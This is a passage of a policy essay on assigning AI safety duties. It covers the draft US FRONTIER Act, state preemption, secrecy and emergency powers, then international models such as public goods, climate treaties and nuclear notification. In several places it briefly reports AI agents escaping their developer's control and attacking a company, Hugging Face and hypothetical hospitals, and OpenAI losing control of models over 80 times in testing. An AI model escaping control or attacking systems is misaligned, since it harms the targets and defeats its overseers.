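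Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, and that a few congressional offices had wanted to see what this would look like (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That is a fair defence of writing the draft, but not of keeping it confidential. Within days of the leak, critics had identified the weakest provisions and Cimino had promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Legislators could get the same benefit without a leak by publishing any bill text that a regulated company sends them.

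### Private judges of public risk

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Part of that job is measuring things like how often a safeguard fails. The rest is a value judgement, such as how many deaths to risk for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Christiano would want elected legislators to make that judgement, but the bill leaves it largely to a private organisation that the developer chooses and pays.

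People harmed by a bad judgement would have little recourse against the verifier. The FRONTIER Act would let them sue a licensed verifier only if they can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Someone who lost only property could not sue the verifier. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields vaccine makers during public health emergencies.

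Fathom, a nonprofit that championed independent verification, replies that the bill sets one public standard, lets verifiers compete over methods, and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails. Competition is useful while nobody knows which tests work best. Immunity also has a purpose, because few organisations would assess these models if one mistake could bankrupt them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a fund for telephone and internet subsidies because the public agency kept the final say. The Secretary of Commerce would likewise keep the final say on whether to stop a model.

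However, the standard that Fathom praises gives very little guidance until somebody decides what counts as a benefit and how to weigh it against a death. The Under Secretary could probably improve on it in the assessment regulations, for instance by setting a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe. Verifiers would then have to check whether a model stayed below each limit, and voters would know which official had chosen the limits.

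### One national law or fifty

When Congress assigns duties, it sometimes also stops states from assigning their own by overriding their laws, which is called federal preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that don't target developers, regulate how other businesses use AI, protect children, and control their own agencies' use of AI. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan.

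Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version of the House bill, drafted in June, that would have overridden any state law specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but only for three years. Section 9 is narrower and has no expiry date.

The meaning of "new" is also unclear. If it refers to duties that states create after the Act passes, California's SB 53 survives. Hashim reads the bill as overriding SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. On that reading, developers might temporarily have no enforceable duty to report incidents or publish safety frameworks. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the federal channel for incident reports need not open for 180 days, and developers have a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could easily prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching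 federal one begins.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that states working in parallel find ideas that a single regulator would miss. Illinois, for example, requires yearly audits, which California's law does not.

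But preemption also has some democratic justification. A developer that changes its model to satisfy California usually changes it for everybody, so people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they can't vote for. Congress represents both states. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could also sue developers for breaking many of the federal rules, so states would lose some power to write duties but gain power to enforce federal ones.

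The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concluded from past cases that differences between state laws don't usually justify preemption by themselves. The market must also be national, with economies of scale that outweigh the value of local choice. The market for AI models is national, but it's doubtful that the economies of scale are large enough, because the three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them can't cost much more than complying with one. Cimino's own condition, that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, seems about right. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting it than Anthropic's draft did, but an expiry date would give Congress a reason to revisit a standard that had become too weak.

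The federal government can also discourage state laws without passing a law of its own. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's senators were free to ignore the letter, but such pressure is harder to justify than a statute because Congress never votes on it and it doesn't replace the state duty with a federal one.

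### What the public doesn't get to see

In 2013 Americans learned that a secret court had interpreted a surveillance law as letting the government collect records of nearly all their phone calls. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the law in Congress, protested that Congress had never intended this. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, but for years hardly anyone could challenge it because hardly anyone knew it existed.

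The FRONTIER Act would withhold a good deal from the public. It exempts verifiers' reports that the government holds from freedom of information requests, though developers must publish redacted copies. The Secretary must publish a final order against a model but not the provisional order that comes first, so officials could suspend a model for weeks without announcing it or giving the public reasons. Congress would get a copy of the provisional order within three days.

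Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a report that explained exactly how a model helped someone make a nerve agent would itself be a catastrophic risk. But the government could announce that it had suspended a model over chemical weapons without releasing the technical details. It could also publish most redacted passages a few years later, when they would be little use to attackers or competitors. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires at least this much, since outsiders can't check an institution whose decisions they don't know about.

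### Protecting the companies already at the top

If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, it adds 0.2 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 20 per cent to the costs of a start-up that spends $100 million. The law may then protect the large developer from competition, even if nobody intended that.

Something like this happened when the EU began enforcing its data protection law in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

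Exempting small companies from the expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does, removes most of this cost. It also makes the law look more like an attack on a few firms, and leaves a small developer with a dangerous model almost unregulated. Any threshold will trade one complaint for another. The complaint about targeting is probably preferable, because large companies can pay lawyers to contest unfair treatment, while start-ups that never launched because of the duties would go unnoticed.

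### Power in one office

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model for everyone or only for "particular persons". A dishonest Secretary could therefore invent a danger and cut off a hostile newspaper or an opponent's campaign from the model. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed the order could face ten years in prison.

A provisional order can last 45 days. Until the Secretary issues a final one, no court may review it except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the order lapse, the company may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. By contrast, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, a judge ruled against him within three weeks and the Supreme Court within eight.

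This worry helps explain Anthropic's draft. Hashim sees it as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted, and Cimino argues that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but thinks the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone. Both concerns are reasonable, and Congress could largely address them by letting an order to halt a model take effect immediately and lapse after seven days unless a federal judge confirms it.

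### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think governments are assigning the wrong duties. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how algorithms affect people's lives, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention superintelligence gets. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

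Loi and colleagues worry that preventing extinction will seem to outweigh addressing any present harm, such as a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring system. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, then lowering its probability by one percentage point counts as saving ten billion, which is more than everyone alive today. But the probability comes from asking experts about something that has never happened, so the result is much less precise than it looks. Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits. They also suggest that human rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding the democracies that would have to respond to it.

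Bareis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered politics or the power of large technology companies.

The critics are right that officials have limited attention. An official who spends the year on virus tests can't also investigate a welfare system that falsely accuses people of fraud. A hiring program that unfairly rejected 100,000 disabled applicants would fall outside every definition of catastrophic risk in the state laws, because it killed nobody and destroyed no property. Which harms deserve an official's time is a political choice that we shouldn't leave to a formula.

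But the case for these safety duties doesn't depend on the trillion future lives. American laws set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, fewer than in many plane crashes, and people can want safe planes without being longtermists. The review by Bareis and colleagues also covers only papers found in a September 2024 search, so it could not take account of the present harm done in July 2026, when AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked a company.

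Many of the duties serve both purposes. Incident reports, independent audits and whistleblower protections would help expose discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones, if legislators defined incidents broadly enough. Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other. They object to frameworks that always put extinction first, and a duty to report incidents doesn't require putting one harm above another. The critics' objection would be stronger if Congress gave up protections against everyday harms in exchange for catastrophe rules. Section 9 leaves states free to protect children and to apply civil rights law to businesses that use AI, but it limits what states can make developers disclose.

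### What a poll can authorise

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

The result makes it hard to dismiss AI safety as a concern of only a few researchers, and it gives legislators in both parties good reason to act. A company that claims the public is demanding faster progress has very little support for that claim.

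A poll answer of "too fast" does not settle which laws to pass. Someone worried about losing a job and someone worried about engineered viruses would both give that answer, and they might want quite different laws. Respondents can also give it without accepting any tradeoff, so it doesn't show whether they would accept slower medical advances, a Commerce Secretary who can switch off a model they use at work, or the loss of their own state's rules. On Christiano's account, citizens authorise such choices through elections and their representatives' votes, after opponents have had a chance to object. A poll can start that process, but it does not give a regulator the authority to halt a model.

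### If nobody assigns anything

Someone will make the decisions while we wait for a proposal with none of these drawbacks, so waiting is not necessarily the legitimate course. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model may well have been wise, but nobody outside the company had a vote on how long the delay should be.

Companies need to justify that control, just as governments do. On Raz's account, they have some authority over technical questions, but less where safety conflicts with their profits. On the democratic account, they have hardly any right to decide how much risk strangers must bear. Customers can leave and shareholders can sell, but a bystander who has never used an AI model faces the same virus. Buchanan and Keohane ask whether an institution keeps to its stated goals, and the developers that weakened their promises to pause would do badly on that test.

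The government can intervene even if no law assigns these duties. Mowshowitz writes that officials have already blocked a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and that their improvised approach damaged relations with American allies. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns against relying on old and possibly unlawful powers that give the affected company no due process, and wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible. Even under a flawed statute, a company would know which official may stop its model, on what evidence, and where to appeal.

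## Can duties be assigned across borders?

A good American statute would settle which official may stop an American company's model, but it would do little about a company in a country with no such law. That company's model could still help start a pandemic that reaches America within weeks. Safety from such a pandemic is a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it helped provide it. No world legislature exists to assign this work, so governments have to agree on who does what. The best division of the work depends on how their efforts combine.

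### The sum, the smallest or the largest

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions can combine into a public good. If each country *i* contributes *xᵢ*, the amount *X* that everyone enjoys may equal the sum of the contributions, the largest of them, or the smallest. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the last case as *X* = min *xᵢ*. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied the same distinction to global problems.

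| Kind of good | Formula | Example | *X* if three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | *X* = Σ *xᵢ* | Limiting climate change | 16 |
| Weakest link | *X* = min *xᵢ* | Eradicating polio | 2 |
| Single best effort | *X* = max *xᵢ* | Deflecting an asteroid | 9 |

Polio can spread again from the last country that still has it, so everyone's safety depends on the country that does the least. By contrast, one good spacecraft is enough to deflect an asteroid, so a rich country might pay for one alone to save itself.

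AI safety includes all three kinds of public good. Research is close to a single best effort, because if one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international Safety Project to pool researchers and computing power, partly because countries may underfund a public good like this. Finding and repairing flaws in the world's software is an aggregate effort. Installing a safeguard that fails if any developer leaves it out is a weakest-link good.

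In theory, free riding should be mildest in weakest-link cases, because a country that does less immediately lowers its own safety. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in the laboratory and found the most free riding where only the largest contribution counted. A later experiment by Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, was less encouraging. People contributed towards a threshold without knowing exactly where it was, and this uncertainty was especially damaging in the weakest-link version, where nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. AI developers face the same uncertainty, since nobody knows how much safety work is enough.

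### Three developers

Suppose three frontier developers are each in a different country. Two are careful, and each has a 0.99 probability of getting through the next decade without causing a catastrophe. The third is careless and has a probability of 0.90. If their outcomes are independent, the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the three probabilities.

| Change | Calculation | Chance that nobody causes a catastrophe |
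|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 | about 0.88 |
| Raise the careless developer to 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 | about 0.97 |
| Raise one careful developer to 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.90 | about 0.89 |

Bringing the careless developer up to an ordinary standard cuts the risk from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent, while making one of the leaders ten times safer cuts it only to 11 per cent. Even if both leaders became perfectly safe, a 10 per cent risk would remain.

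Small independent risks roughly add up, so every developer's risk counts, but the largest one offers the most room for improvement. This differs slightly from Hirshleifer's weakest-link formula, which would put the joint figure at 0.90 however much the leaders improved. The number of developers also matters, since twenty developers as careful as the leaders would have a joint chance of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is worse than that of the original three.

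A government that wants to protect its citizens should therefore ask where the most dangerous developer is. For the United States, that developer may well be at home, since OpenAI lost control more than 80 times during testing. If the most dangerous developer is abroad, stricter rules for careful domestic companies achieve little and could backfire. If one of the leaders moved to a country with lax rules and its figure fell to 0.95, the joint figure would drop to about 0.85.

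The government would do better to share its tests with the careless developer's regulator, help train that regulator's inspectors, or make safety a condition of selling in its own market. The EU already does the last of these through the AI Act, which covers companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that coordination doesn't require identical rules everywhere but does require attention to the gaps between them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that checking compliance will probably need several countries' help, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

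The figures in the example are invented, and they assume that all three models are equally dangerous. A careless developer that is five years behind may be harmless because its model can't yet help anyone make a virus. But the usual gap is shorter: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If those models are the weak link, a leader's caution gives everyone else about a year at most to prepare.

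### Who must stop a massacre?

In 1994, while killers were murdering about 800,000 people in Rwanda, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there to a few hundred. Many governments could have helped, but none had been assigned to do so. In 2005 the world's governments endorsed the responsibility to protect, under which each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also declared themselves prepared to act through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if a state manifestly fails to do this.

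The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argued in *The Duty to Protect* (2006) that an atrocity bad enough to permit intervention is also bad enough to require it. But until someone decides which state must intervene, this is only an imperfect duty, and any state can say that the responsibility fell to another. Tan concluded that states ought to create institutions that assign the task.

In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), James Pattison argues that the duty to intervene falls on the most legitimate intervener available. Legitimacy depends mainly on who is likely to be effective, but also on factors such as how the intervener treats civilians and whether its own citizens support the mission. If the most legitimate intervener fails to act, the duty passes to the next in the ranking. Most AI laws lack such a backup. However, governments will disagree about the ranking,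 and a state that doesn't want to intervene can always argue that another is more legitimate.

In practice, the first half of the arrangement is clear, but the second half depends on politics. The Security Council authorised force in Libya in March 2011, and NATO's campaign ended with the fall of the Libyan government. Russia and China objected that the campaign went beyond protecting civilians, and they vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. A similar arrangement for AI would probably work even less well, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers and either could veto action against its own companies.

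Courts have had more success in singling out one state. Every party to the Genocide Convention must try to prevent genocide. In 2007 the UN's International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had breached this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica, because it had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and didn't use it. By the same reasoning, the state with the clearest duty to restrain an AI developer is the one whose laws the developer must obey. But such a ruling can achieve little, since the judgment against Serbia came twelve years after the killings and the court awarded no compensation.

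### Targets and pledges in the climate treaties

The climate treaties are meant to divide duties among states according to "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state must help, but those that have emitted more or can afford more must do more. Under the 1992 framework convention, all parties report on their climate policies, developed countries must also adopt policies to limit emissions, and the richest of them help fund poorer countries' efforts.

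The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical emissions targets for developed countries. All 36 countries that participated fully in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, though nine had to use credits from elsewhere and the collapse of Soviet-era industry helped several others. The shared duty to limit emissions still went unfulfilled, as global emissions rose by almost a third between 1990 and 2010. China had no target, the United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew. *Tragedy of the Climate Commons* (Sekeris, 2015) blamed modest goals and the absence of the biggest polluters.

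Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 because each could write its own pledge. American state laws similarly require AI companies to write their own safety plans. Both approaches have the same weakness, because a country or company can promise little and keep its word. The International Court of Justice limited countries' freedom to set their own pledges in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that each pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. But the committee that oversees compliance is by design "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the United States has left the agreement twice.

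The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to stop using the harmful chemicals and a fund to help with the cost. It also banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out almost all of the chemicals. AI, like those chemicals, has few producers, and governments could withhold advanced chips or access to their markets from countries that refuse basic rules. However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model.

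### What Chernobyl's neighbours were owed

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and workers realised that the radiation had come from abroad. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification. The convention requires a state to tell others "forthwith" about an accident on its territory that could affect their safety through radiation, and the state must give the accident's time, place and nature.

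The convention specifies nearly everything that a vague duty leaves open, but it still depends on a state's willingness to admit that something has happened. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that an accident had occurred and notified nobody. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the convention may not have required notice. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face for much the same reason.

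The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which aims to prevent accidents, gives prime responsibility for a plant's safety to the company that holds the licence and requires the state to make sure the company meets that responsibility. Each state must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. About every three years, governments report on their plants and question one another, but the convention sets no penalties.

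Japan was a party to this convention when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, but its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Other governments had had years to object, yet Japan created an independent regulator only after the accident. Peer reviewers can point out a fault like this, but they can't make a government correct it.

A notification agreement would still be the easiest of these models to copy for AI. If an American company's agents broke into a Japanese hospital, the US government would have to tell the Japanese government within, say, 24 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. This would cost very little and give away few trade secrets. The threshold for reporting would need to be lower than in the nuclear convention, because escaped software doesn't set off alarms in the next country as reliably as radiation does.

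### Does international law already require states to act?

New treaties take years, so it would help if states already had a legal duty to regulate dangerous AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they do:

1. AI may threaten human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but few can show that it is zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.
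3. This principle began in environmental law, but it is now a general principle of international law and also covers dangerous technologies.
4. The human right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, and human rights bodies have read precaution into that duty.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and create a system of licensing and supervision to reduce it.

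The third step is the weakest, and Druzin and colleagues fairly cite the authorities against it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. On a milder reading, it permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to. Even this reading would be useful, because a government that banned an imported model could defend itself in a trade dispute by relying on respected scientists in the minority.

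The fourth step has problems too. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint that people living on low-lying islands brought against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a danger 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee didn't find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government that had started to draft AI rules could make the same defence. China has also never ratified the main treaty that protects this right, though Druzin and colleagues reply that the right binds every state under customary international law.

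Critics also object that precaution ignores the lives AI could save. John McGinnis, a law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would postpone regulation until officials know more, because he considers the benefits of AI certain and the existential risk uncertain. The reply draws on Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. That seems a good answer to the demand for proof, but it doesn't settle how many medical advances to give up for a small reduction in an unknown risk. Governments can also interpret "cost-effective" very differently.

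### The climate opinion and due diligence

The 2025 climate opinion provides a firmer basis for part of this argument. The International Court of Justice held that every state must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. It isn't obliged to succeed, but it must use all the means reasonably available to it. The Court specified what this involves:

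- laws that control private companies as well as public bodies, with real monitoring and enforcement;
- assessment of risks, using the best available science;
- attention to international standards;
- precaution where there are plausible signs of danger;
- notice to other states, and consultation with them, where an activity puts them at risk.

States owe more when they have more resources and when the harm is more likely and more serious. A state can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that many countries caused the harm together, a principle some national courts had already applied in climate cases. The Court also said that a state commits its own breach when it fails to regulate private companies' emissions, which answers the objection that it isn't responsible for what those companies emit.

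The list suits AI well, but the Court was applying a duty to protect the environment, and a cyberattack on a bank does not harm the environment. Such an attack may fall under an older rule from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The word "knowingly" makes this rule narrower than the environmental duty, although a government that has read about 80 losses of control would find it hard to claim ignorance.

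The other difference is how settled the science is. The Court set a stringent standard because it regarded the risk from climate change as indisputable, and it relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments approve. There is no comparable consensus on the risks of AI, so a court would probably set a less stringent standard. Precaution might still require states to investigate those risks, but not to shut anything down.

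International law probably requires a country with frontier developers to assess the dangers, regulate its companies in some serious way and warn its neighbours, at least about harms as foreseeable as break-ins. It probably doesn't require any particular test, licence or limit, and it is doubtful whether a duty to prevent extinction exists as such. The United States could cite California's and New York's laws as evidence that it complies, since international law treats a country's states as part of that country. A critic could reply that the world's richest country has better means than laws that cap most fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation.

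That argument is unlikely to win in court. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) explains that the opinion is authoritative but not binding. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general authority to hear cases against it. Still, the opinion helps clarify who may demand that states meet their climate duties. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* says states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so a country can complain before it suffers harm such as flooding.

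The law may soon become clearer. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* describes how the Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up due diligence in 2025. Its first report on the topic, in April 2026, acknowledged how unclear the subject is. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a report on due diligence for AI by the UN's human rights office, which wants states to check for human rights risks throughout the life of an AI system.

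### Countries with no developer and no vote

If an engineered virus killed 1 per cent of people everywhere, more than two million Nigerians would die. Yet no Nigerian company trains a frontier model, and Nigerians don't vote for the legislators who regulate these models. A country in this position can complain that others expose it to danger without asking, and that their rules for reducing the danger could also keep it from sharing in the benefits.

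In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to gain materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They contrast two inventions. In the early 1600s, a family of London surgeons developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, then kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other car maker use the design for free.

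Safety techniques should clearly be shared freely, as the seat belt was. In the example of the three developers, the leader could do far more good by giving its methods to the careless company than by perfecting its own model. Publishing the model itself is riskier. Open weights let a laboratory in Lagos use a model without anyone's permission, but they also let a terrorist use it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Cheap access through a service that its operator can monitor would provide many of the same benefits with less danger, though Nigeria would then depend on a foreign company that could cut it off.

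Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit from the technology as separate from the right to a say in how it is governed. This matters because governments could easily offer people benefits instead of a say. Giving people free medical software, for example, doesn't entitle anyone to put their lives at risk.

Poorer countries have reason to be suspicious of such bargains. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Those five still hold most of the world's warheads, and India has always refused to join the treaty, which it considers discriminatory. An AI agreement in which countries promise never to build frontier models should therefore specify what they will receive in return and when, such as a guaranteed amount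 of computing time each year.

Duties could fairly differ between countries here too, within limits. Nigeria shouldn't have to fund a testing institute as large as America's. But a developer that moved to a poor country with no regulator would be no less dangerous there, so exempting that country would defeat the purpose. Richer states should pay for its regulator instead, as they paid to help poorer countries comply with the ozone treaty.

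### A framework centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with clear responsibilities and representation for countries at every level of development. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the project. The proposal is dated November 2025, and its contributors posted it to a research archive in November 2026.

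The proposal is right that a club of rich countries would lack both legitimacy and reach, but some of its evidence is less convincing. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but such counts also rise when journalists pay more attention. The proposal is also not neutral. The Conference is based in Beijing, and the proposal criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, which is China's position in its dispute with Washington over chips. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but no American frontier developer.

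That absence matters more than it would for an aggregate effort, since a framework that leaves out any of the main developers leaves out some of the largest risks. Bengio and colleagues had more success in bringing the rivals together. Their contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. But they agreed on research priorities, which give nobody a duty. They consider safety research an area of mutual interest, because rivals can often share it without losing much competitive advantage. Restraint is harder to agree on, because each side has to give something up and trust the other to do the same.

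The UN could meanwhile give rival states a shared account of the science and the law, which they find hard to create for themselves. In 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. If the panel's reports became as authoritative as the IPCC's, a government could no longer defend inaction by pointing to disagreement among experts. The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on AI, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the request. The Assembly requested the climate opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people.
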